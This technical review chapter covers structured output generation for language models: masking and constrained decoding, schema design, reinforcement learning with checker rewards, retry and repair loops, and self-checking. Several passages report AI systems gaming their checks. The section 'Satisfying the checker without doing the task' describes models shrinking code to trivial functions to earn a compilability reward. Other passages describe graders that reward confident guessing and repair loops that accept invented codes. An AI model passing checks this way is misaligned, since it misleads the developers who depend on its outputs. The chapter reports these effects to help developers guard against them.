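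In SHIM, Özgü and colleagues estimate h with a small separate model. They generate 1,000 outputs without a mask, check which are valid, and train the small model to predict validity from the parser state and the next token. Training takes at most five minutes per grammar. During generation, the engine multiplies each allowed token's probability by the estimate, so the output remains valid even if the estimate is wrong. The table shows averages over 14 grammars for short logical expressions, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

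| Method | KL divergence from exact conditioning | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, using only the next token | 0.129 | 2.45 |
| SHIM, simple formula | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |

The simple formula was even faster than ordinary masking, probably because it led to shorter outputs. Özgü and colleagues limited ASAp to 100 outputs per grammar. It might have done better with more, but it was already the slowest method. In a timing test, MCMC took 2.4 to 20 times as long as SHIM for each valid output.

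The simple formula came closer than masking to exact conditioning on three of four SQL queries, but did worse than masking on the only query that joined two tables. With the full SQL grammar, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one output, while SHIM took a few seconds. Özgü and colleagues did not measure whether the outputs were correct. Exact conditioning preserves the model's relative probabilities among valid strings, so it helps only to the extent that those probabilities favor correct answers.

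### The dispute over reasoning

In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam and colleagues reported that models did worse on reasoning tasks when they had to reason inside a JSON object than when they could answer freely. The company .txt replied that the comparison was unfair. Later studies have produced conflicting results on whether masking itself causes such losses.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* argues that masking changes the content of the answer. In its proposed method, a model first writes a draft without constraints, and then a masked model turns the draft into JSON. On GSM8K, this raised the score over ordinary masking from 15.2% to 39.0% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 86.4% to 95.2% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. An answer counted only if it was both correct and valid. The schema put a `steps` field before the `answer` field, so the ordinary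 masked models could also reason before answering. The method's advantage is that the model can reason in free text first.

The method also uses more tokens. On MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, it raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 15.0% to 38.2%. When both methods had the same total budget of 600 tokens, the score rose only from 14.0% to 17.4%. A 1-billion-parameter model gained more, from 6.4% to 15.8%, with a budget of 900 tokens.

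The paper attributes the losses to steps with a low feasible mass, such as an opening brace where the model would have started with ordinary words, but this explanation is incomplete. If every valid output starts with the same brace, masking divides all their probabilities by the same feasible mass at that step, which cannot favor a wrong answer over the right one. The forced opening matters because the model then has to answer before working out the solution. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find x if 3(2x − 1) = 81, and the schema has only an answer field. The masked model wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. After a draft, it wrote the correct answer, 14.

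Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Constrained Decoding* that masking is not to blame for wrong answers. Using the feasible-mass formula, they prove that if the prompt and reasoning are fixed, masking cannot lower the probability of a correct answer that the format allows. Masking raises that probability if it removes any token with a positive probability along the answer's path.

The formula also implies that masking cannot lower the expected score if the score counts only outputs that are both valid and correct, because masking never lowers the probability of any such output. The formula applies to the whole output, including any reasoning in it. This result requires the same prompt and length limit with and without masking, and a mask that allows everything the scoring accepts.

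Masking cannot lower the score of greedy decoding. If the unmasked greedy output is valid, the mask allows every token in it. Each was the most probable token at its step, so it is also the most probable allowed token, and the output stays the same. If the unmasked greedy output is invalid, its score was already zero.

The evidence against masking in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* comes partly from a difference in scoring. The paper's main test of the cause compares masked and unmasked answers to MATH500 problems, but counts an unmasked answer as correct even if its JSON is invalid. Elsewhere, the paper reports scores for unmasked models that count only answers that are both correct and valid. The table compares these results.

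| Model size (parameters) | No mask: correct in any format | No mask: correct and valid | Masked | Free draft, then masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| 3 billion | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| 7 billion | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| 8 billion | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| 14 billion | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

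Masking seems to lower scores by up to 28 points compared with unmasked answers in any format, but when the unmasked answers also had to be valid, it barely lowers scores and often raises them slightly. The two unmasked columns may come from slightly different prompts, but the pattern fits the proof by Nguyen and colleagues.

Some of the paper's other results look like exceptions. On GSM8K, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 91.1% with instructions alone and 86.4% with a mask. A gap this large would be very unlikely if the proof's conditions had held, so the prompts probably differed or the mask blocked some outputs that the scoring accepted. Scores were also often lower with masking in a test on symbolic expressions, where the instructions specified one pair of markers around the answer and the grammar required a different pair.

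Models still lose accuracy when they convert a draft to JSON. For the four models examined in the paper, 16% to 27% of correct drafts led to a wrong or invalid final answer. One possible cause is the backslash, which LaTeX uses for commands and JSON for special characters. The LaTeX command for a fraction, `\frac`, must be written as `\\frac` in JSON. If a model writes only one backslash, the JSON is still valid, but a parser reads `\frac` as a page break followed by "rac".

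### Reasoning inside JSON and before it

Nguyen and colleagues also compared masked and unmasked generation on the same prompts, using eleven open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to join the last letters of four names. The models either reasoned in a field of the JSON object or wrote free text first and then a JSON object with the answer. The mask required valid JSON and an answer of exactly four letters.

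| Model | Reasoning inside JSON: no mask | Masked | Free text first: no mask | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 2.0% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0% | 9.8% | 54.2% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.6% | 79.6% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 23.1% | 88.9% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 90.4% | 93.3% | 93.9% | 95.7% |

Masking improved every result in the table, as expected from the proof. Some of the largest gains reflect strict scoring. An unmasked answer failed if the model put the JSON in a Markdown code block, even though many programs would accept it.

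When the models wrote free text first, most of the gain came from the length rule. A mask for the JSON format alone left Llama's score at 53.6%, and adding the length rule raised it to 71.0%. In one case, a model correctly found the letters o, y, a and a but wrote "oya", and the mask led it to write "oyaa" instead. If the reasoning had been wrong, the rule could have turned an obviously incomplete answer into a wrong one that looked complete.

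Where the model reasons can also affect its score. With a mask in both cases, Llama scored 2% when it reasoned inside JSON and 71% when it reasoned in free text first. The difference was only 2.4 points for the largest Qwen model, and Qwen3 8B did slightly better when it reasoned inside JSON. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such differences to the prompt and the output format, and cite a similar conclusion in *The Format Tax* (2026) by Lee and colleagues.

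Both sides can be right because they compare different things. Masking does not reduce the number of valid, correct answers when everything else stays the same. But a developer who replaces free answers with JSON enforced from the first token also prevents the model from reasoning in free text first, which can reduce accuracy considerably. This may be why a DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion parameters, trained to reason before answering, produced fewer perfect objects in LLMStructBench when the software enforced the schema.

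The loss is largely avoidable if the mask starts only after the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues do this in a single pass, using a special token to switch the mask on, which adds fewer than 15 tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* reports a loss even when the mask applied only to the final answer. A small reasoning model scored 51.2% on MATH500 with this mask and 63.2% when its answers were unconstrained. But the unconstrained answers did not have to be valid JSON, so the drop could come from the mask, the difficulty of writing mathematics in JSON, or both.

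### How schema design affects the answer

The proof by Nguyen and colleagues assumes that the format allows the correct answer, but a schema can violate this assumption without anyone noticing. Suppose a schema requires a due date for every invoice, and one invoice has none. The model gives a probability of 0.95 to `null`, JSON's missing value, and 0.05 to the quotation mark that would begin a date. The mask blocks `null`, so the model must invent a date, and the output looks like any other valid record. Exact conditioning would not help, since it also excludes every output without a date. If the schema allows `null`, the probability of an invented date falls to 0.05. The model may then sometimes write `null` when the invoice does have a date, so developers should test for both errors.

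The wording of the allowed values also matters. Nguyen and colleagues had four models classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", then used a mask that allowed only other words, such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points, although the new words could express the same judgments. The insurance example suggests that if a model is likely to write `not approved`, it is safer to allow that phrase or to choose alternatives that start with different tokens.

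Field names can act as instructions. Once the mask has forced a name into the output, the model predicts the value from text that includes that name. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) tested this by renaming the field `steps` to "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". The longer name appeared in the enforced schema, in the schema shown in the prompt, or in both. The table shows some of the largest effects on accuracy.

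| Model and test | `steps` in both | Long name enforced only | Long name in prompt only | Long name in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 81.3% | 89.1% | 84.2% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 60.5% | 48.5% | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, MATH500 | 41.8% | 24.0% | 43.0% | 47.4% |

On GSM8K, enforcing the longer name without mentioning it in the prompt helped five of the seven models and harmed two. Most effects on MATH500 were too small to distinguish from chance. In the table's two cases of harm, the model scored best when the prompt and the enforced schema both used the longer name. A mismatch between prompt and schema may have caused the losses, so developers should probably use the same field name in both and test any new name before using it.

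## Training with a checker's reward

Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward trains the model to produce fewer invalid outputs, whereas a mask blocks invalid tokens without changing the probabilities the model gives them. A checker scores each complete output, and training uses the scores to adjust the model's probabilities. In the simplest version, a valid output scores 1 and an invalid one scores 0.

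### What the checker adds to valid examples

In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which was used to train DeepSeek-R1, the model writes several outputs for the same prompt, and training compares each output's reward with the group's average. Suppose an invoice earns 1 if it parses and 0 if it doesn't, and seven of eight parse. The average is 0.875, so the broken invoice's reward is 0.875 below average and each of the others is 0.125 above. Training lowers the probability of the broken invoice and raises that of the others.

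The earlier example of a model that has written `{"amount": 40` shows how training with a checker's reward differs from learning only from valid text. If a brace or a comma always leads to a valid file and a parenthesis never does, training pushes the score of token i by pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) on average, where pᵢ is the token's probability, rᵢ is the reward that follows it, and r̄ is the average reward.

| Token | Probability | Push from one training text that continues with `}` | Average push from the checker's reward |
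|---|---|---|---|
| `}` | 0.880 | +0.120 | +0.0007 |
| `,` | 0.119 | −0.119 | +0.0001 |
| `)` | 0.0008 | −0.0008 | −0.0008 |

Next-token training and the checker's reward lower the probability of the parenthesis by an equally small amount, because the model rarely writes it and so rarely loses a reward for it. But next-token training also lowers the probability of the valid comma, while the checker's reward raises it slightly. The checker matters most when the training text contains errors. If a trailing comma appears 2% of the time in the corpus, next-token training moves its probability toward 2%, while the reward moves it toward zero.

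Penalties alone can improve a model. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen models on mathematics problems only by penalizing their wrong answers. The models became more likely to solve a problem, whether they had one try or up to 256, and often did as well as models trained with GRPO. Lowering a wrong answer's probability raises the probability of other answers that were already fairly likely, which only helps if some of those are right. Hamdan and Yuret observed the reverse effect on school science questions. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on wrong answers lowered the likelihood of right answers, although none appeared in that training.

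### The optimum with a KL penalty

Reward alone does not determine what the model should write. A model that produces the same valid invoice for every customer earns the maximum reward of 1. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this training, the reference model π_ref:

J(π) = average reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution is

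π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / C

where C makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, one can rewrite the objective as J(π) = β(ln C − KL(π‖π*)), which is largest when π equals π*. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same formula covers training on human preferences, with a different source for r. It interprets the result as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

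With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the probability of every valid output by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, before rescaling. The odds of an invalid output fall by that factor, and the relative odds among valid outputs stay the same. In the insurance example, the forbidden phrase `not approved` drops from 50% to 0.005%. `rejected` rises to 80%, `approved` to 16% and `not applicable` to 4%, compared with 52% for `not applicable` under masking.

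As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches exact conditioning, though for any positive β the invalid outputs keep some probability. How close it gets depends on the starting model:

| Valid before training | Valid at the optimum, β = 0.5 | Valid at the optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99.995% |
| 10% | 45% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 6.9% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 69% |

In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) therefore suggests choosing the desired share of valid outputs, μ, and calculating β from it. If a is the share of valid outputs before training, then 1/β = ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + ln((1 − a)/a). A target of 90% requires a β of 0.23 for a model that starts at 10% and 0.46 for one that starts at 50%.

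Exact conditioning on validity has a KL divergence of −ln a from the reference model. For a model whose output is valid 90% of the time, this is 0.105 nats, which barely changes the next-token loss on a 500-token document. With β = 0.1, removing all invalid outputs would add a penalty of about 0.01 and raise the average reward by 0.1, so this objective strongly favors validity.

### Why training falls short of the optimum

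Mroueh (2025) proves in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that repeated GRPO updates with a KL penalty raise the success rate above the reference model's. The proof assumes that each update reaches its optimum, but real training works from a limited number of samples.

If valid outputs are rare, most groups contain none. A model with a 1% success rate fails all eight attempts at a prompt 92% of the time, and a group whose rewards are all equal gives GRPO no training signal. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) shows that the GRPO objective for each prompt includes the factor √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. The factor falls from 0.5 at a 50% success rate to 0.1 at either 1% or 99%, so the signal also weakens when errors become rare.

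The model may also be unable to represent the optimum. In Dymetman's toy example, the outputs are strings of three digits from 0 to 2, and a string is valid if its first and last digits match. The trained model conditions only on the previous digit, so it has no access to the first digit when it generates the last. It can still produce a valid string almost every time by repeating a digit. At β = 0.2, the strings 000, 111 and 222 together had 97% of the probability, and at β = 0.1 the string 000 alone had 97%. Exact conditioning would have given about half of the probability to the six valid strings whose middle digit differs from the other two.

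A large language model is far less restricted than this, and Dymetman presents the collapse as a tendency, not a theorem. But he cites several studies in which models trained with verifiable rewards solved more problems on the first try but fewer when given many tries, sometimes fewer than the base model. Less variety does little harm if the remaining answer is right, but if it is wrong, sampling again will probably produce the same error.

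Other objectives preserve more variety. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) train directly toward the exactly conditioned distribution and can choose how much precision to trade for diversity. On a benchmark of proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, their method covered more of the problems than any earlier method they compared. Training still involves a choice between precision and diversity. In Dymetman's example, the closest match to exact conditioning by one standard measure was valid only 39% of the time, barely more than the 35% before training. Hanneke and colleagues' rectangle example shows the same conflict between coverage and validity.

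### An early test on small programs

*Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis* (Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues, 2018) combined rewards with a syntax mask. Its model wrote programs in Karel, a teaching language that moves a robot around a grid. The model was given five pairs of grids, each showing the grid before and after a program ran, and had to write a program that produced the same changes.

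Many programs can fit the same five pairs, but next-token training treats only the reference program as right. Bunel and colleagues instead gave a reward of 1 to any program that worked on all five pairs and on a sixth that the model had not seen. The table shows how often the model's top program worked on all six.

| Training | 1 million examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the reference program | 71.9% | 12.6% |
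| Reward, with randomly sampled programs | 68.4% | 0% |
| Reward, with the most probable programs | 75.7% | 25.3% |
| The same, also rewarding variety and speed | 77.1% | 24.2% |

The zero is probably because a weak model seldom finds a working program by random sampling. All the models trained with rewards started from the model trained by imitation, and training with rewards from scratch did not work well. With the most probable programs and 1 million examples, the share of answers identical to the reference fell from 39.9% to 8.2%, but more answers worked because the model had learned other correct solutions.

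The mask can be used during training as well as afterwards, so training compares only programs that parse. In a separate test without rewards, a handwritten mask made little difference with 1 million examples (72.1% with the mask, 71.9% without), and Bunel and colleagues suggest that the network had already learned the syntax from that much data. With 10,000 examples, the mask lowered the score to 9.8%, but a second small network that learned the syntax from the examples raised it to 17.0%.

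### Rewards for following a schema

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to JSON. They collected about 40,000 schemas and asked models to write any object that satisfied a given schema. Some schemas included extra instructions, such as a phone number format, or text full of characters that must be escaped in JSON. The table shows the share of valid outputs for schemas the models had not trained on.

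| Model | Before | Fine-tuned on examples | Trained with a schema reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5% | 60.6% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.5% | 56.5% | 72.5% |

GPT-4o scored 61.1%. Part of the reward's advantage is practical. Lu and colleagues could not get enough valid examples for the complicated schemas, and a validator works without them.

A plain pass-or-fail reward was much less effective. In a shorter experiment, it raised the smaller model's score only from 28.5% to 31.2%. A validator that gave partial credit for the correct share of an output raised the score to 35.6%. Letting the model write comments about the structure as it went raised the score to 44.9%; the validator ignored these comments.

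The skill did not always carry over to other tasks. On tool calls, the larger model scored 70.1% after training with the reward and 52.7% after fine-tuning, but the smaller model scored 57.0% with the reward and 64.1% after fine-tuning. On GSM8K, with answers in JSON, the larger model's score fell from 95.9% to 90.9%.

The main test did not measure whether values were correct, because the models could invent the content of each object. *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests models that read images, used a reward that covered both schema validity and correct values. It scored an object by the share of fields that matched the reference and multiplied that score by 0.8 if the object violated the schema. Training a 3-billion-parameter model with this reward greatly increased the share of valid objects but only slightly improved field accuracy. The paper suggests that a model this small learns less from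 its own attempts than from the outputs of stronger models.

### Rewards for code and training under a mask

A program has to pass several checks, so training can use a series of rewards. *DHRCL* (Wang, Li and Cheng, 2026) rewards the share of the code that parses, successful execution, the share of tests passed and similarity to the structure of a reference solution. Training emphasizes syntax first, then execution, then tests and structure, and moves on when progress stalls. The share of tests passed counts throughout. The table shows the results for programs that Qwen3-8B wrote for six collections of programming problems.

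| Result | Before training | Pass-or-fail reward | DHRCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 8.0% | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Crash or timeout | 14.5% | 12.8% | 8.8% |
| Wrong answer | 32.7% | 32.0% | 36.1% |
| Passed all tests | 44.8% | 47.9% | 50.3% |

The combined share of syntax errors, crashes and timeouts fell by 8.9 percentage points, while the share of working programs rose by 5.5 points and the share of programs that ran but gave wrong answers rose by 3.4. Partial credit also made training more informative. With the pass-or-fail reward, 66% of the groups had nearly identical rewards for all eight programs, compared with 20% under DHRCL. Wang and colleagues used no KL penalty in the GRPO-style training, so the formula for the optimum does not describe those runs.

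Almost one program in 20 still had a syntax error after training designed to reduce such errors. An exact mask would have removed them but would not have taught the model to write programs that pass the tests.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write better output under a mask, so that it avoids valid but wrong outputs like `not applicable` in the insurance example.

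During training, the model writes several outputs under the mask. All of them are valid, so they would all earn the same reward for validity. Instead, the original model scores each output by how likely it is given the input and by how well the input could be reconstructed from it. Both scores use probabilities without the mask, because the mask's rescaling would hide how unlikely a forced choice was. The method needs no reference answers.

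Tuccio and colleagues tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on translating English into written sign-language notation, classifying scientific abstracts and finding names in text. Performance rose by an average of 9.8 points on a 100-point scale compared with greedy decoding under the same mask. Using both scores together helped in all nine cases, while using either one alone sometimes made the results worse.

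Training raised the largest model's score on finding names from 75.2 to 78.7 points, but the same model without this training reached 85.7 by searching through several candidate outputs, which takes about three times as much computation per answer. A new grammar also requires new training, so the method suits a fixed format better than an agent whose tools change with each request.

### What remains of next-token prediction

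One objection to the argument about next-token training is that current assistants are no longer just next-token predictors, which is true of their training objective. A checker's reward depends on the complete output, so training on it can lower the probability of an early choice that causes an error hundreds of tokens later. The model no longer has to make errors as often as they appear in its training text. Its probabilities may also stop being calibrated, in which case the Is-It-Valid bound no longer implies that it must make errors.

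But the assistant still chooses each token from a softmax, which gives invalid tokens some probability. It also starts from what next-token training taught it, and the reward can only strengthen outputs the assistant sometimes produces. This is why Bunel and colleagues had to begin with imitation. The limit need not be permanent, since each improvement can make new successes possible.

The reward covers only what the checker tests, on the kinds of prompts used in training. A reward from a JSON parser does not teach a model to copy an account number correctly. A reward for correct facts can teach the model particular supplier codes. It can also teach the model to leave a field empty when it does not know the code, depending on how the reward scores an empty field.

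### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues point out that a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else always favors guessing. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine use this scoring. Search tools do not remove the incentive, because when a search finds nothing, a guess still scores better than "I don't know."

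Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model's chance of being right is c, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if c is greater than t. With t = 0.9, an error costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose 1 point on average by answering, and one that is 95% sure would gain 0.5. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt such rules, since developers have little reason to optimize for a separate test of guessing if it lowers their scores on the main ones.

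Training rewards can also favor guessing. If a supplier code on a scanned invoice is unreadable, a reward for matching the reference favors any guess over `null` unless the reference is `null`. A schema validator that requires a code can be worse, because it gives full reward to an invented code and none to `null`.

### Satisfying the checker without doing the task

A reward can also teach a model to pass the check in a way the developer did not intend. In *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints*, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021) trained a small GPT-2 model only on Python functions that compiled, but only 56% of the functions it then wrote compiled. When they rewarded it for compiling, that share rose quickly, but most of the functions shrank to a single line.

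The checker did not require functions to do anything useful, and the length formula suggests why writing shorter ones works so well. If 56% of 100-token functions compile and the risk per token is constant, about 94% of 10-token functions will compile, even if the model has learned nothing new about Python.

Using the original model's probability as the reward for working code made the problem worse. Korbak and colleagues also tried a reward equal to the original model's probability for a function if it compiled and 0 otherwise. Eventually all the trained model's functions compiled, but it wrote the same short function almost every time, because the most probable function earned the highest reward.

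Training toward exact conditioning avoided both problems. More functions compiled, and they stayed varied and became only slightly shorter. The model also became slightly better at predicting unseen real code. Korbak and colleagues suggest that compilability gave the model information about the data that next-token training had not captured.

Tests leave similar gaps. The sixth pair of grids in Bunel and colleagues' reward guards against programs that fit only the five visible pairs. In *SO-Bench*, the reward depends mainly on the fields, so a valid object with the wrong values receives a low reward. Developers also need to evaluate the trained model with tests not used in its reward, because a rising score on the training checker could come from better programs or from shorter ones.

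## Checking outputs after generation and trying again

A developer can also check each finished output without changing the model. If the output passes the check, the software returns it. Otherwise, the software has the model try again. A blind retry generates a new output from the original prompt, while a repair gives the model the error message, usually with the failed output, and asks for a correction.

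### How many tries it takes

Let v be the probability that a single try is valid. If the checker makes no mistakes and the tries are independent, the probability that k tries all fail is (1 − v)ᵏ. With v = 0.8, three tries all fail only 0.8% of the time, and retrying until one passes takes 1/v = 1.25 tries on average. Long outputs need more tries. A 2,000-token file with a 0.1% risk of a fatal error per token is valid 14% of the time, so three tries all fail 65% of the time, and the average rises to 7.4 tries.

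With greedy decoding, retrying the same prompt normally produces the same output. Sampling avoids this, but some inputs are still harder than others. Suppose a model always writes valid files for half of a company's schemas and does so 60% of the time for the rest. The average is 80%, but three tries fail for 3.2% of files, four times the 0.8% expected if every file had the same 80% chance of success. If the model never succeeds on a fifth of the schemas and always succeeds on the others, retries don't help.

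*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured this effect on mathematics problems. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was right in 27% of its attempts. Ten tries included a right answer for 61% of the problems. That figure would have been 96% if all the problems were equally hard, but the model almost never solved 44 of the 128. Adding a second model, Gemma-7B, helped less than one might expect because it tended to fail on the same problems.

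Coding agents also tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 147,002 runs on real software issues and measured how similar the outcomes were for the same issue, on a scale where 1 means all runs on an issue succeed or fail together. The four combinations of model and agent software scored between 0.71 and 0.82. After 20,000 tokens, none of the paper's predictors could distinguish runs that would succeed from runs that would fail on the same issue. In 216 of 224 settings with a shared token budget, letting runs continue solved more issues at a lower average cost than restarting them.

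### Blind retries and repair

A repair usually takes more computation than a blind retry, because the model has to read the error and often the failed output too. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, therefore compared the two with the same number of programs. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, when GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each once, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 independent programs. With two programs repaired ten times each, the pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 independent ones. Varied first attempts were more useful than repeated repairs. The model's explanations of its errors were a weak point. When people wrote the explanations instead, the share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

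Newer models seem to repair their code somewhat better. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave four models up to five attempts at each HumanEval problem.

| Model | Solved with repair | Solved with blind retries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens, but that comparison is unfair because the blind method generated five programs for every problem, while repair stopped at the first one that passed. If the blind method had also stopped at the first passing program, it would probably have used fewer tokens than repair. The two methods also used different sampling temperatures.

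The kind of error mattered more. Across seven models, repair fixed about 77% of undefined names and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of programs that ran and gave a wrong result. An error message about an undefined name identifies the mistake, whereas a failed test shows only that a mistake exists. Repair should therefore work fairly well for broken formats, although a parser may stop well after the mistake, as it does with the missing quotation mark in the invoice.

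In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) tested which part of the feedback helps. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote programs for a simulated robot arm. After each of 252 failures, it had up to five more tries, with different additions to the prompt.

| Addition to the prompt | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| None (blind retry) | 68.3% |
| Advice for the error that occurred | 85.3% |
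| Advice for a different error on the same task | 86.1% |
| One fixed piece of advice per task | 86.1% |
| The failed program, with advice and a request to edit it | 21.4% |

The advantage over blind retries held at equal token budgets. But advice about the wrong error helped just as much, so the model probably benefited from general instructions for the task rather than from information about its failure. A developer could put such instructions in the first prompt. When Aphale and Singh did so, first-attempt success rose from 19.3% to 36.9%, though they also changed the wording of the request. But in one task that required the robot to grip an object by its rim, advice to grip the center lowered recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%.

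*To Run or Not to Run* (2026) reports that coding agents fixed about as many bugs, at a much lower cost, when researchers limited how often the agents could run code. Test results helped agents confirm a correct idea but sometimes led them away from one. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) finds that repair attempts quickly become less effective, and proposes clearing the conversation and starting again. In Arimbur's tests, the first two repairs produced 76% to 95% of the total gain, so one or two repairs followed by a fresh start seems a sensible default.

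A repair loop can also hide errors. If a registry check rejects a misread supplier code and the software prompts the model for a correction, the model may supply another company's code, which passes. Letting the model mark the code as unreadable is safer.

### The limit set by a weak checker

A parser makes almost no mistakes about syntax, but a checker for correctness often does. Let c be the probability that an output is correct, and f the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts. If it accepts every correct output, an accepted output is correct with probability

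c / (c + (1 − c)f)

With c = 0.1 and f = 0.05, this is 0.1/0.145, or 69%. The number of tries does not appear in the formula. The table uses Iyengar's formula for a loop that stops at the first accepted output.

| Tries allowed | Correct output accepted | Wrong output accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| 3 | 25.9% | 11.6% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 54.6% | 24.6% | 20.9% |
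| 30 | 68.3% | 30.8% | 0.9% |

More tries produce more accepted outputs, but in every row 31% of the accepted outputs are wrong. A better checker, with f = 0.01, would raise the share that are correct to 92%, and a better model, with c = 0.5, would raise it to 95%.

When tasks differ in difficulty, outputs accepted on later tries are less likely to be correct than those accepted early. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 1% of the time on the other half, with f still at 0.05. Of the outputs accepted on the first try, 94% are correct. By the third try, the easy tasks are almost all finished, and only 28% of newly accepted outputs are correct. If a wrong output does as much harm as a correct one does good, the loop should stop after two tries.

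Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real programs. They accepted programs that passed HumanEval's ordinary tests, then judged them with a much larger set of tests. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of tries was often below ten, even ignoring the compute used, and for some weak models it was zero. Some models could not match a single try by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries, because too many of the programs that passed were wrong.

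Wrong programs from stronger models are harder to catch. Iyengar found that HumanEval's tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Accepted programs from stronger models are still more often correct, because they write fewer wrong ones. But f depends on the model as well as the checker, so a developer who changes the model needs to measure f again.

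Checkers also reject correct outputs, which matters most when there is no second try. In one test on SWE-bench Verified, a model-based filter lowered the share of issues an agent resolved in a single attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%.

### Whether a model can check its own work

A model can usefully check its own output only if it rejects most of its mistakes. Some evidence suggests that models can do this. For example, some can recognize package names they invented.

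Iyengar studied eight language models as judges of another model's answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, replacing a single judgment with a majority vote of nine raised the share of correct final answers by 4.8 percentage points when there were 64 answers to choose from. On MATH-500, it made almost no difference. With a single judgment, 93% of correct answers were accepted, but so were 51% of wrong ones. If half of the answers are correct, only 65% of those accepted by such a judge will be correct. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and voting cannot remove errors that most judges share.

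A model's explanation of its failure can also make the next attempt worse. In an earlier test by Aphale and Singh, the robot model recovered from 56.0% of its failures when it wrote a critique of each failed program before retrying, a lower rate than with blind retries.

Self-checking is more reliable if the model can run a program. For example, it can calculate an IBAN's remainder with a few lines of Python instead of predicting whether the number is valid.

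### Proof assistants

Proof assistants come closest to a perfect checker. In Lean, a person or a model writes a mathematical statement and its proof in a formal language. A small trusted program, the kernel, then checks every step. The model can guess and fail thousands of times, because the kernel rejects any proof with a gap. The kernel may also reject a proof based on a sound idea because one step is badly written, but then the model only has to try again.

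Retries can make a model more consistent without greatly extending what it can prove. *CAPRI* (2026) tested the repair of broken proofs in Isabelle, another proof assistant. The model succeeded in 22 of 36 runs with a single attempt, and in 31 with up to four attempts and error messages. But the number of different tasks solved rose only from ten to eleven, so the extra successes came mainly from tasks the model could already do.

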